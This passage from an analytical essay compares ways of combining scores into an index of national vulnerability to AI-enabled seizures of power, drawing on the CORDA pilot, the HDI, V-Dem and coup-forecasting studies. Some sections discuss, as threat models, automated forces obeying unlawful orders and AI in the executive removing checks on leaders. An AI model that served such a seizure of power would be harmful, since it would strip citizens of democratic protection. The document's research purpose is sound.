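times the same gain in institutions. With p = 1 the second bracket drops out and only the fixed price is left. With any lower p, the price of dispersion rises as dispersion gets scarce. In Country A, institutions are nine times dispersion, so with equal weights the price is nine raised to the power 1−p.

| Rule | p | Elasticity of substitution | Protection, Country A (0.9, 0.1) | Protection, Country B (0.5, 0.5) | Price of dispersion in Country A |
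|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 81 |
| Minimum | Minus infinity | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | No gain suffices |

Country B's score is the same under every average because its two components are equal. Country A's score falls from equal to B's to a fifth of it. Under the geometric mean, A ties with Country C, which has 0.3 on both components, so A's excellent courts raise its score, but only from 0.1 to 0.3.

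These trade-off rates apply to very small changes, and they can rise as institutions compensate for more lost dispersion. Suppose A's dispersion falls from 0.10 to 0.09. An institutional score of 0.91 would offset the loss under the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean would require the maximum score of 1.0. Under the harmonic mean, no institutional score would be high enough, even if the scale had no upper limit.

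The choice of p also changes which improvements a government has reason to make. Raising A's score for courts from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.05 to its protection under the arithmetic mean, less than 0.02 under the geometric mean and nothing under the minimum. Raising its score for dispersion from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.05, 0.12 and 0.10 respectively. Nardo and colleagues compare a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on each. Both have the same arithmetic mean, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. One more point on a weak indicator raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while one more point on any indicator raises the second's by 4%.

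In an index of wellbeing, the choice of p is largely a matter of values. Decancq and Lugo describe a p below 1 as a preference for more equal achievements, and reasonable people can differ about how much income makes up for poor health. In an index of power seizure, the right p depends on how seizures succeed, which is a matter of fact even if nobody knows it yet. Choosing p = 1 assumes that a point of judicial independence gives the same protection whoever controls the AI. Choosing p = 0, the geometric mean, assumes that, with equal weights, a 1% improvement in institutions makes up for a 1% loss of dispersion, so courts do less good in absolute terms as control narrows. Using the minimum assumes that someone seizing power always finds the easiest route and that no other barrier slows them down. The harmonic mean is appealing because it lies between the geometric mean and the minimum, but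 it's hard to think of an account of how coups work that would single it out.

### Zeros, and too many good scores

With p at zero or below, one score of zero makes the whole index zero. A country where a single person commands all advanced AI would be scored as having no protection, whether its other institutions were at 0.9 or 0.2. This may be appropriate if total control of AI makes courts irrelevant. But under min-max scaling, the worst country in the sample always scores zero, even if its control of AI is only slightly more concentrated than its neighbours'. A geometric mean would then give that country an index of zero because of which other countries were in the sample.

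Builders can avoid this by setting a floor, but the choice of floor is itself a hidden judgment. With institutions at 0.9, a floor of 0.01 on dispersion gives a geometric mean of 0.09, and a floor of 0.1 gives 0.30. Nardo and colleagues report a proof that the geometric mean suits indicators in different units, such as kilograms and pounds, because changing the units does not change the ranking. That argument fails here because it requires each scale to have a true zero, and a min-max score has only a conventional one.

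The number of components also affects how much strong institutions can offset a low AI score. In the six-component version, Country A's arithmetic mean was 0.77. The geometric mean, the textbook remedy for compensation, lowers this to 0.62, but A remains well ahead of B because five institutional scores outweigh one score for AI. The harmonic mean lowers A's score to 0.39 and reverses the order.

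Decancq and Lugo mention a solution for components that substitute for one another to different degrees. The builder first combines related indicators using one value of p, then combines the resulting groups using another. The ordinary average of A's five institutional scores is 0.9, and the geometric mean of that and dispersion is 0.30, as before. Adding more institutional indicators no longer reduces the AI score's weight. Decancq and Lugo also mention letting p depend on the scores. An index could use a p near 1 while an army consists mostly of people and a much lower p as machines replace them, which would answer Munda and Nardo's objection about interaction. However, the builder would have to specify how fast p should fall, and no data on that exist.

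### The error of direction

All these results come from protection scores, where high means safe. Many builders will have vulnerability scores instead, because they want to measure vulnerability. Suppose Country A's vulnerability scores are 0.1 for institutions and 0.9 for AI, and Country B's are both 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B, which makes A the safer country because lower scores now mean safer.

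The builder used a geometric mean to stop A's courts from hiding its concentrated control of AI, but this hides the concentration more than the plain average did. A geometric mean always pulls towards the lower score, so it exposes a weak point when low scores mean danger but hides it when they mean safety. The correct calculation subtracts the geometric mean of the protection scores, 0.30, from 1, which gives a vulnerability of 0.70. The arithmetic mean gives the same result whether protection or vulnerability scores are averaged, which may be why people who are used to it don't expect the problem.

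Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, state that an index where higher is better needs a downward penalty for imbalance, and so a p below 1, while an index where higher is worse, such as one for poverty, needs an upward penalty and a p above 1. On the vulnerability scores, p = 2 gives A 0.64 and p = 3 gives 0.71, both above B, as they should be. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, which is exactly equivalent to taking the minimum on protection. At finite values of p above 1, the two scales do not match neatly. Applying the rule to protection scores and converting to vulnerability at the end is simpler, and safer for anyone who later edits the spreadsheet.

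The mistaken formula, a geometric mean of vulnerabilities, would be defensible if a seizer had to both defeat the courts and capture the AI. Analysts multiply risks when several things must all go wrong before harm occurs, and in that case strong courts would protect Country A. But an analyst who uses the formula while believing that strong courts cannot offset concentrated control of AI will publish a wrong ranking, and nothing in the output will look wrong.

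### Penalties for imbalance

Another approach keeps the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty for unevenness. The Mazziotta-Pareto index multiplies the mean by 1 minus the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a country's scores divided by their mean. Country A's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. The protection score is therefore 0.5 × 0.36, or 0.18. Country B's scores don't vary, so its score stays at 0.5. As with the power mean, the formula depends on whether high scores are good or bad. *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) specifies a minus sign where high is good and a plus sign where high is bad.

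Country A's Mazziotta-Pareto score of 0.18 equals its harmonic mean because the two formulas are algebraically the same for two equally weighted components. They differ when there are more components. In the six-component version, A's Mazziotta-Pareto score is 0.65, far above its harmonic mean of 0.39 and again above B's score.

The formula treats imbalance as a weakness in itself, which can produce perverse results on a scale from 0 to 1. A country with institutions at 0.9 and both dispersion and command-chain controls at 0.1 gets a penalized score of −0.02, which is below the bottom of the scale. If its institutions improve to a perfect 1.0, the score falls to −0.05 because the country has become more uneven. Mazziotta and Pareto avoid this in their own example by rescaling every indicator to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, which keeps the coefficients of variation small.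 But this rescaling also makes every score relative to the other countries in the sample, which rules out a fixed threshold for dispersion.

Their 2020 paper suggests a more useful option for a builder who can't decide how much compensation to allow, which is to publish an interval from the minimum to the arithmetic mean. Country A's interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, and Country B's is the single point 0.50, so B is at least as safe as A on any of these rules. Country C, at 0.30, falls inside A's interval, so which of the two is safer depends on the rule. Mazziotta and Pareto found both situations among the Italian regions in 2017. Calabria had slightly more wellbeing than Sicily whatever the degree of compensation, while Liguria and Valle d'Aosta changed places between the two ends. Intervals don't give readers a single ranking, but they show which comparisons depend on the contested choice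 of how much compensation to allow.

### Necessary and substitutable parts

None of these formulas determines which components should be able to replace one another. Goertz (2006) approaches that question through the structure of concepts in *Social science concepts*, which includes a chapter, written with William Dixon, on substitutability and weakest-link measures. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book contrasts the classic approach, which defines a concept by necessary and sufficient conditions, with one based on family resemblance.

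A valid will is a classical concept, defined by necessary conditions. In many countries it needs a signature and witnesses, and twenty witnesses don't make up for a missing signature. Sport is closer to a family-resemblance concept. Most sports involve exertion, rules, competition and equipment, but chess and mountaineering can both be called sports even though each lacks something on that list. The natural formula for necessary conditions is the minimum, since a case is only as good as its worst required part. The natural formula for substitutable traits is a sum, or a count of how many are present.

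Most institutional constraints seem able to substitute for one another to some extent. A free press can partly make up for an inattentive legislature by exposing a plot, and an independent court can protect an election that a partisan commission would have rigged. It is much less clear that any of them can substitute for dispersed control of AI once machines can hold the capital city. This is a reason to use the grouping described earlier, which averages the institutions' scores and applies a stricter rule when combining that average with the score for control of AI.

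Each added necessary condition, though, makes it harder for a country to count as secure. If countries had to pass six tests, and each country had an independent 80% chance of passing each one, only about a quarter would qualify. A long list of necessary conditions will rate most countries as insecure without helping anyone decide what to fix first.

Conceptual analysis also has limits. If a builder defines a "secure state" as one with dispersed control of AI, Country A fails by definition. Whether someone could actually seize power there depends on its officers and its machines, and the definition is no evidence about either.

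### The defence of adding

The arithmetic mean still has serious arguments behind it. Decancq and Lugo attribute its popularity to its simplicity and clarity of procedure, and Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, who favour alternatives, still call linear rules very intuitive. A legislator can check an average by hand and see how much each component contributed. Under a geometric mean, the contribution of the courts depends on the AI score, so it has no separate figure. The average's transparency has limits, however. The European Commission's *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing* points out that such indices often contain trade-offs that are difficult to discern.

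The arithmetic mean is also more stable when data are uncertain. Suppose Country A's dispersion score can only be placed between 0.05 and 0.15, which would be optimistic for data on who can give orders to armed machines. The arithmetic mean then lies between 0.48 and 0.53, and the geometric mean between 0.21 and 0.37, while the minimum varies by the full 0.10. Rules that limit compensation put the most weight on a country's worst score, and for many countries that will be the AI score, which rests on the poorest data. The choice of rule can also change real rankings substantially. When Nardo and colleagues recalculated the Technology Achievement Index for 23 countries, South Korea came fifth with an arithmetic mean, ninth with pairwise comparison and sixteenth with a geometric mean.

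The most important argument for averaging is that an index builder shouldn't declare one factor decisive without proof. No one has yet seized a state with AI, so nobody can show that control of it overrides everything else. Nardo and colleagues conclude that no aggregation method is better than another in advance, provided it is internally coherent and its builder is open about the purpose. On this view, an average is the modest choice because it gives every component some weight and leaves others to settle whether one is decisive.

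Uncertainty about how the two scores combine gives some support for averaging them. Country A's protection is 0.9 if a seizer must both defeat the institutions and gain control of the AI, and 0.1 if either is enough. An index builder who can't tell which is true and gives them even odds should expect a protection of 0.5, the arithmetic mean of the two scores. The same holds for any two equally weighted scores, because the two possible protection levels are always the higher score and the lower one.

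But even odds are still an assumption, and the arithmetic mean applies them to every country, whether its army is almost entirely human or mostly machines. If the builder thinks it 75% likely that the AI route bypasses the institutions, A's expected protection is 0.30, the same as its geometric mean. At 90%, it is 0.18, the same as its harmonic mean. These matches are particular to A's scores.

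## What happens when existing indices are recalculated

Country A's scores were chosen to be uneven. Real countries' scores may be more even, in which case an average and a stricter rule would rank them in much the same order, and the argument over compensation would matter little in practice. One way to check is to recalculate an existing index with only the rule changed and see which countries change rank.

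### The CORDA pilot

Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues did this in 2026 with their pilot index of vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding. They call the result the CORDA score. CORDA describes itself, in *CORDA Democracy Preservation Fellowship open until Monday, 30.03*, as a group of students who care about democracy. The pilot covers 27 countries and sorts its indicators under five drivers, each of which AI could make worse:

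- Economic inequality: AI displaces workers, and a state that lives off AI revenue instead of income tax has less need of its citizens.
- Information environment: synthetic content and targeted propaganda make it harder to know what is true.
- Elite defection: winner-take-all fortunes from AI break up the usual arrangements among powerful people.
- State capacity: AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, and companies exploit the gaps.
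- Polarization: social media algorithms amplify outrage.

A country's score is the simple mean of the five, and higher scores mean greater safety. Denmark ranked first with 86.2 and China last with 28.6. The top ten were all liberal democracies, and Snell and colleagues suggest that resilient institutions plausibly buffer these countries against AI's effects. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because 88 of the pilot's 117 indicators measure the health of democracy and 29 concern AI. Liberal democracies would probably have ranked near the top even if their institutions provided no buffer.

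The designers included the 88 indicators so that authoritarian states would score worse than democracies with the same AI capability. Their colleague Jeba Sania had told them about finding, in an unpublished case-study project, that AI starts to endanger politics at a lower level of capability under authoritarian regimes. If that finding holds up, it supports partial compensation, since strong institutions would let a country absorb more AI before the danger begins. But the index can't represent this effect because it adds up its indicators. The democracy indicators lower China's score by the same amount whatever happens with AI, and a one-point deterioration in an AI indicator lowers China's and Denmark's scores equally.

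Switching to a geometric mean would make this worse. Suppose an index has two components, institutional strength and dispersion of AI control, and dispersion falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The geometric mean drops by 0.07 in a country with institutions at 0.9, but by only 0.03 in a country with institutions at 0.2. An index builder who believes that AI becomes dangerous sooner where institutions are weak has to write that into the formula.

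The pilot also omits the factor that matters most for power seizure, the integration of AI into the executive branch. Forethought and others warn that this could remove the officials who check a head of state. Snell and colleagues say the pilot's state-capacity driver, which is about regulators falling behind, doesn't cover it. They found such scenarios hard to measure because so much depends on how a government deploys AI. Recalculating the pilot can therefore show how sensitive a real ranking is to the rule, but not whether good courts make up for concentrated control of AI.

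### Why New Zealand fell

The pilot's ranking was almost always robust when Snell and colleagues tried other scales, weights and ways of filling gaps in the data. The exception was the geometric mean, which moved New Zealand, for example, from 10th to 19th because its polarization score was relatively weak.

Nine places out of 27 is a large drop for a change of formula, but a country doesn't need an extreme profile to lose ground this way. For example, a country might score 80 on four drivers and 30 on polarization, while a rival scores 68 on all five. The first country leads by 70 to 68 under the arithmetic mean but trails by 66 to 68 under the geometric mean. If a dozen countries in the middle of the table are within a few points of one another, one that loses four points falls behind most of the others.

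New Zealand's numbers would be the same if its 30 were for economic inequality, or anything else, instead of polarization. A geometric mean penalizes any low component without treating a particular one as decisive. People who want concentrated control of AI to cap a country's score usually reason that machines will carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. The pilot includes no such mechanism for polarization, which is just where New Zealand is weak. New Zealand's fall is good evidence that the aggregation rule matters, but it is no evidence that control of AI should override institutions.

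If the builder adopted a weakest-link rule out of concern about AI, replacing the mean with the minimum, political polarization alone would determine the order of the top 18 countries, two thirds of the pilot's ranking. Polarization is the lowest driver for each of them, so their other four scores would no longer count. It also has by far the lowest internal consistency of any driver, meaning that its indicators agree poorly with one another, and its scores span only 32.3 points, against roughly 60 for the other drivers.

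Missing data are also a problem, because in the pilot an indicator counts only for the countries that have it, and a country isn't penalized for a gap. One missing indicator among many usually distorts an average only a little, but under a weakest-link rule a country can escape its worst score by not reporting it. Governments don't usually publish who can give orders to armed machines. If Country A's score for control of AI were missing, its protection would be 0.9 under every average from the arithmetic mean to the minimum.

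### Thirteen methods on ten invented countries

One pilot may be atypical, so a wider comparison is useful. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* applies 13 methods to ten fictitious countries, scored on carbon emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. Two of the countries are extreme. One is rich and polluting, with 0 on both environmental components and between 0.70 and 0.93 on the other three. The other is poor and clean, with the maximum of 1 on both environmental components and 0 on the rest.

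| Rank out of ten | Plain average | Geometric mean | Minimum | PROMETHEE | Median | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich polluter | 8 | 9 (tied) | 9 (tied) | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Poor, clean country | 10 | 9 (tied) | 9 (tied) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Good on all five | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Excellent except for income | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The polluter ranks first under principal components analysis mainly because of how the technique sets weights. It finds the combination of scores that varies most, and richer countries in this dataset tend to pollute more, so it gave the environmental scores negative weights and the polluter's zeros helped its ranking. Compensation has a much smaller effect, since moving from the plain average to the minimum lowers the polluter by only one place.

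Changing the weights lowers the polluter's rank more. One of the 13 methods is a weighted average, which allows full compensation, but it ranks the polluter last because it puts half the weight on the two environmental components. A low rank for a lopsided country therefore doesn't show that the rule limits compensation.

The median behaves in the opposite way. It does not depend on how bad the worst scores are as long as they are in the minority, which is why the polluter rises to sixth. On the six-component index described earlier, Country A's median is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if one person controlled all the country's AI. The median therefore looks wrong for this purpose, although the review calls it highly non-compensatory and recommends it for monitoring critical shortfalls. The European Commission's Resilience Dashboard uses it this way, taking the median of a country's percentile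 ranks.

Only a veto removes the polluter altogether. Multicriteria mapping, another of the methods, excludes any country that scores below 0.2 on either environmental component. It doesn't exclude the poor, clean country, which has the lowest possible scores for health, education and income, because the veto covers only the environment. PROMETHEE, which compares countries in pairs and had no veto here, ranks that country fifth. A veto applies only to the failures its designer anticipated, so an AI index that vetoed only concentrated control of AI would not limit the rating of a dictatorship with five competing suppliers.

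The review measures disagreement between methods with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the countries in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It reports 0.90 between the plain average and the geometric mean, 0.75 between the plain average and the minimum, and 0.60 between the plain average and PROMETHEE. From these and similar figures, it concludes that changing the kind of aggregation changes the policy story. But recalculating the three correlations from the review's own table of rankings gives higher values, about 0.97, 0.88 and 0.71. Even the published figures show less disagreement when the pairwise methods are compared with the weighted average and the geometric mean, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.84.

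So the rules mostly produce similar rankings, and the largest differences are for countries with an extreme shortfall in some area. This suggests that the choice of rule doesn't make a whole ranking arbitrary. The differences matter more for an index of power seizure, because the countries that host the leading AI companies are probably the most likely to resemble Country A, and readers will look them up first.

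The review favours limiting compensation, which may well be right for wellbeing. It bases this view on nine conditions set out at the start, one of which is that no dimension can be fully compensated by gains in another. An average fails that condition by definition, and the rankings of ten invented countries provide no further support for the condition.

### What the Human Development Index changed

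Organisations whose indices governments use have had to choose how to combine the components. The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, and until 2010 the United Nations took their arithmetic mean. *Improving the Measurement of Human Development* (Herrero, Martínez and Villar, 2010) proposed a geometric mean instead, and the UN adopted one that year. According to NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, the purpose was to stop the three components from being perfect substitutes.

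Comparing the rankings before and after 2010 does not isolate the effect of the rule, because the UN changed other parts of the index in the same revision. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* points out that only life expectancy stayed the same. The UN also replaced the measures of income and education and the limits it used for scaling.

In the most instructive criticism, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion objects that the new formula greatly reduced the implicit weight on long life in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users won't realize it. The weight changed because a geometric mean rises more when a low component improves than when a high one improves by the same amount. In a poor country that scores 0.2 for income and 0.6 for life expectancy, a gain of 0.01 in the income score used to offset a loss of 0.01 in life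 expectancy, and now offsets a loss of about 0.03.

An AI index would have the same problem. In a country with institutions at 0.2 and dispersion of AI control at 0.8, a geometric mean lets a gain of 0.01 in institutions offset a loss of 0.04 in dispersion. A builder who chose this rule to make control of AI count for more would make it count for less in such countries, which are the ones where AI becomes dangerous soonest if Sania's finding holds up. The geometric mean is therefore a sensible correction for Country A but a doubtful one for a country with the opposite profile.

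Two variants of the Human Development Index are closer to what an AI index needs. One multiplies the ordinary index by 1 minus a score for environmental pressure, so a country with a pressure score of 0.3 loses 30% of its rating, however high that rating was. The designers chose one factor in advance to scale down everything else, which an ordinary geometric mean of equal components doesn't do. The other variant adjusts for inequality. The UN computes it as a geometric mean of geometric means, taken first across the people in a country and then across the three dimensions. If command-chain controls were scored the same way, good controls on the navy's machines wouldn't fully make up for bad controls on the army's.

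### V-Dem's compromise

V-Dem's index of electoral democracy mixes the two approaches. Teorell, Coppedge and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Electoral Democracy with V-Dem Data*, introduced it, and the formula, as Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* reproduces it, is

index = ½ × (E × C × A × S × F) + ½ × (⅛E + ¼C + ¼A + ⅛S + ¼F)

where E stands for elected officials, C for clean elections, A for freedom of association, S for suffrage and F for freedom of expression. The second half is an ordinary weighted average. The first half, the product, acts on the "weakest link" argument. V-Dem (2026) still lists both halves in the March edition of its guide to the indices.

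Suppose a country has perfect scores except for clean elections, where it scores zero. The product is then zero, the average is 0.75 and the index is 0.375. Free speech cannot raise the index further, because the country's other scores are already at the maximum. The formula therefore caps the index without a separate veto, and the cap falls gradually as elections get worse.

However, the product also gives low scores to countries that are mediocre at everything. A country with 0.5 on all five components gets 0.27, less than the 0.34 for a country with 0.9 on four components and 0 on clean elections. An AI index that copied the formula would have the same problem. With two equally weighted components, the formula gives Country A 0.30 and Country B 0.38, the order that people worried about concentrated AI would expect. With six components, the order reverses, and A gets 0.41 and B gets 0.26.

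Multiplying also assumes that each component matters more when the others are high. If clean elections improve from 0.1 to 0.2, V-Dem's index rises by 0.045 where the other four components are at 0.9 and by 0.016 where they are at 0.5. This is plausible for democracy, since an honest count does little good if the opposition can't organise. It is unclear whether dispersed control of AI works the same way. Having several AI suppliers may protect a country more when courts can stop a president from merging them, or it may matter most where nothing else constrains him.

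### Categories, and refusing to add

Some organisations don't use a formula to combine scores. The EU counts a household as at risk of poverty or social exclusion if it falls into any one of three categories, which is a strict weakest-link rule with a yes-or-no result. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) rates 174 countries on representation, rights, rule of law and participation, and keeps the four separate rather than merging them into what it calls a "mash-up" index, so high participation can't hide a weak rule of law. An AI index could likewise publish institutions and control of AI side by side. That would avoid claiming more than is known, but a ministry comparing two countries' exposure would have to combine each country's two scores itself, and would probably average them.

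The Human Rights Foundation's Tyranny Tracker, described in *Tracking Tyranny in an Age of Democratic Backsliding* (El-Hage, Jamal and Piaggio, 2026), also classifies countries without using numbers. It sorts 179 countries and territories into democracies, hybrid authoritarian regimes and fully authoritarian regimes. Researchers gather evidence under 45 indicators, and the foundation's regional heads then judge whether a country has crossed a threshold. The courts matter most, and the test is whether the outcome is genuinely uncertain when a government's conduct comes before a judge.

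The Tracker classifies Singapore as hybrid authoritarian, where the Economist Intelligence Unit has called it a flawed democracy, because its courts may be efficient but rarely, if ever, rule against the government in politically sensitive cases. Mexico remains a democracy on the Tracker because its Supreme Court has kept issuing rulings that constrain the executive, despite the executive's attacks on judges and a new system of electing them. El-Hage and colleagues say that if the new system ends such rulings, that would be the decisive factor in reclassifying the country. They state without qualification that a country can't credibly claim to be a democracy once its judiciary stops being an effective check on the executive. This rule works as a veto, so strengths elsewhere can't offset a captured court.

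A veto based on the courts alone would give no warning of a seizure by automated force. El-Hage and colleagues defend their emphasis on courts partly by arguing that by the time courts routinely approve a government's abuses, the other checks have typically weakened or failed. But someone who commanded enough machines could seize power much earlier, while the courts were still ruling against the government every month, and the Tracker would list the country as a democracy until the day of the seizure.

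The Tracker's test could apply to machines better than its choice of component does. An assessor could ask whether the outcome would be uncertain if a country's automated forces received an unlawful order. If everyone knows the machines would obey, the country fails the test, even if its judges are good.

Judgments of this kind are harder to check than scores. A critic can recalculate the CORDA pilot with a different type of mean and report that New Zealand drops nine places, but challenging the Tracker's judgment on Mexico means rearguing the case from the evidence against staff of an advocacy organisation who know it well. However, the Tracker's builders have had to say which check they consider decisive and why, which averaging five drivers does not require.

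### What a different ranking proves

When critics attacked the new Human Development Index for making Africa look worse, the UN office that produces it replied in a guest post on NYU DRI's website that people should judge a method by the soundness of its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. There is the same temptation to judge a vulnerability formula by its results. Someone who thinks Country A is in danger will favour the geometric mean because it gives A a worse score, and someone who trusts A's courts will cite New Zealand's 19th place as a sign that the formula is broken, but neither reaction is evidence about how states fall.

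Recalculating an index with a different formula shows which countries' ratings depend on the disputed choice of formula. So far, these are mainly countries that score well on some measures and poorly on others. Finding out which formula is right requires data on outcomes. A researcher with such data could compare how often power seizures occurred in countries with strong institutions but tightly held control of force, and in countries that were middling on both. The rates should be about equal if averaging is right, but clearly higher in the first group if the weakest-link rule is right.

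## Statistical studies of coups and democratic breakdowns

Political scientists have studied for decades which countries are likely to suffer a coup or lose their democracy. Their data cover dangers including poverty, economic crises, wars in neighboring countries and armies that meddle in politics, but not control of AI. If strong institutions lowered the risk of a seizure of power when one of these dangers was present, that is some evidence for letting them offset concentrated control of AI in a vulnerability score. If they made no difference, an index builder would need a reason specific to AI for including that offset.

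### How to test for compensation

Suppose a researcher scored six groups of 100 countries from 0 to 1 on the strength of their institutions and on how widely command of the armed forces is spread. The table shows how many countries in each group would suffer a power seizure under four assumptions about how the two scores combine. All the numbers are invented.

| Institutions, dispersion of command | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest link | Either strength is enough |
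|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The most common test adds an interaction term to a regression. This term is the product of the two scores, and it allows the effect of one score to depend on the level of the other. Under the arithmetic mean, concentrating command adds 10 seizures whether institutions are strong or weak, so the interaction is zero. Under the weakest-link rule, it adds 20 where institutions are strong and none where they are weak, because countries with weak institutions are already fully exposed. If either strong institutions or dispersed command is enough to protect a country, concentrating command adds none where institutions are strong and 20 where they are weak.

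A finding that a danger does more harm where institutions are weak is evidence that strong institutions can offset the danger, and by more than averaging the two scores would allow.

A more ambitious test estimates the elasticity of substitution by finding the value of p that makes the power mean best fit the outcomes. If countries scoring 0.9 and 0.1 have 15 seizures, the same number as countries scoring 0.3 on both, the best fit is the geometric mean, which has an elasticity of 1. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15 seizures and 10 at the usual significance level, a researcher would need nearly 700 countries in each group, and the world has only about 200. Researchers enlarge their samples by counting each country once per year, but observations of the same country in consecutive years, such as Canada in 1991 and 1992, are barely independent. None of the studies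 below estimates an elasticity.

Necessary condition analysis tests whether seizures stop once institutions are strong enough. The researcher plots each country's institutional strength on the horizontal axis and its loss of democracy on the vertical axis, then checks whether the corner where strong institutions and large losses would meet is empty. A line along the edge of the empty area marks the largest loss any country suffered at each level of strength. The bigger the empty area, the more tightly institutions limit losses. In the table, the corner is empty only if either strength alone is enough to prevent a seizure, because then none of the 200 countries with institutions at 0.9 falls.

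If no country had ever combined strong institutions with concentrated command, the data would show no breakdowns in countries with that combination, whichever of the four assumptions was true. The researcher also couldn't calculate the interaction, because one of the four numbers it requires would be missing. The absence of breakdowns is therefore good news only if some countries had that combination.

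### Regime type and factionalism

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, built a forecasting model for a CIA-funded task force. They found 141 episodes of civil war, mass killing, state collapse or sudden fall of a democracy between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people, and had usable data on the start of 117. They matched each of these with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared conditions two years before the episode began.

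Four variables were enough to classify about 80% of the cases correctly: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. A partial democracy with factionalism, meaning polarized, winner-take-all competition between rival blocs, had about 37 times the odds of instability of a full autocracy. A partial democracy without factionalism had about 6 times the odds. A full democracy had 2.7 times the odds, but this difference was not statistically significant.

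Vreeland objected that the underlying data count some low-level violence, such as intimidating voters, as factionalism, so a model that uses the data is partly using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest to their model, the effects of regime type didn't change significantly.

Factionalism thus multiplies the odds by about six in a partial democracy. This model can't show whether it does less damage in a full democracy, because the scale of political participation that records factionalism also helps decide which countries are full democracies, and a country with factional politics doesn't qualify. If a strong democracy turns factional and then collapses, the model counts the collapse as a partial democracy's. A later paper, *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies*, notes that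 long-standing democracies are not immune to instability, although their disruptions tend to be shorter and less violent.

The model does say something about institutions and the other dangers. Take a full autocracy with low infant mortality and peaceful neighbours as the baseline. A full democracy with high infant mortality has about 18 times its odds of instability, which is still less than half the odds of a factional partial democracy with low infant mortality. With four neighbours at war, a full democracy has about 59 times the baseline odds and is worse off than a factional partial democracy in a peaceful region. Good institutions outweigh poor public health in this calculation, but they don't outweigh a region at war. (The estimate for neighbouring wars is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 3 to 142 times the odds.)

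These comparisons partly reflect an assumption. The model multiplies the odds and has no interaction terms, so it assumes that democracy reduces the odds by the same proportion everywhere and therefore prevents the most episodes where the other dangers are greatest. This is close to multiplying vulnerabilities, which lets a strong component offset a weak one even more than averaging does. Most statistical models of rare events work this way, so their good forecasts are only indirect evidence that a strong component can make up for a weak one.

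Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a more complicated model. They tried many combinations of variables and trained neural networks, which can detect interactions that researchers haven't specified in advance, but nothing forecast substantially better than the simpler model. That counts against a very large interaction in either direction, but with 117 cases they could easily have missed a moderate one.

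The model gives full autocracies the lowest odds of instability, since a ruler who has already removed every check faces little of it. A vulnerability index that treated stability as protection would therefore give such a country an excellent score. In a test on 1995 to 2004, the model placed 18 of 21 outbreaks of instability among the riskiest fifth of countries, along with 233 country-years without an outbreak. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a reassessment of the model, reports that its predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked in that decade. If institutions protected countries better in some decades than in others, an index that always let them offset the same amount of danger would be wrong much of the time.

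### Old democracies and rich ones

The age of a democracy is a rough stand-in for the strength of its institutions. Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, treats consolidation as something researchers must infer from a large, lasting drop in a democracy's risk of breakdown. *The hunt for stable democracy*, his summary for general readers, counts 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Coups caused 55 of them and takeovers by elected incumbents caused 27.

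Svolik found that the risk of a coup drops sharply after about two decades of democracy. The decline corresponds to a fall in the annual risk of breakdown from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200, which lowers the chance of a breakdown over twenty years from 46% to just under 10%. He found no such drop for incumbent takeovers. He suggests that coups happen to governments too weak to hold on to power, while takeovers are carried out by incumbents who have accumulated too much of it.

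If Svolik is right, a democracy's age protects it least against the incumbent, who is also the person best placed to command automated force. A head of state who controls automated forces is more like an incumbent than a coup plotter, because he already holds office and doesn't have to persuade the army to change sides. That would weaken the case for expecting old institutions to offset concentrated control of AI.

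Weyland (2020) reads the evidence differently in *Populism's Threat to Democracy*. He cites the same article for the claim that democracies eventually become much safer from incumbents too, and writes that the risk is infinitesimal after about sixty years. The two statements may be compatible, since Svolik's main result concerns new democracies. Twenty-seven takeovers are also a very small sample for detecting a decline that might come only after half a century.

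*Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), a draft of the article published in 2023 as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, provides a partial check. Treisman ran survival models, which estimate how the yearly risk of an event varies with a country's characteristics, on several datasets of democracies. He used three of the datasets to distinguish coups from takeovers by insiders, and in two of those three, longer experience of democracy was associated with a significantly lower risk of insider takeover. This favours Weyland's reading, though not decisively.

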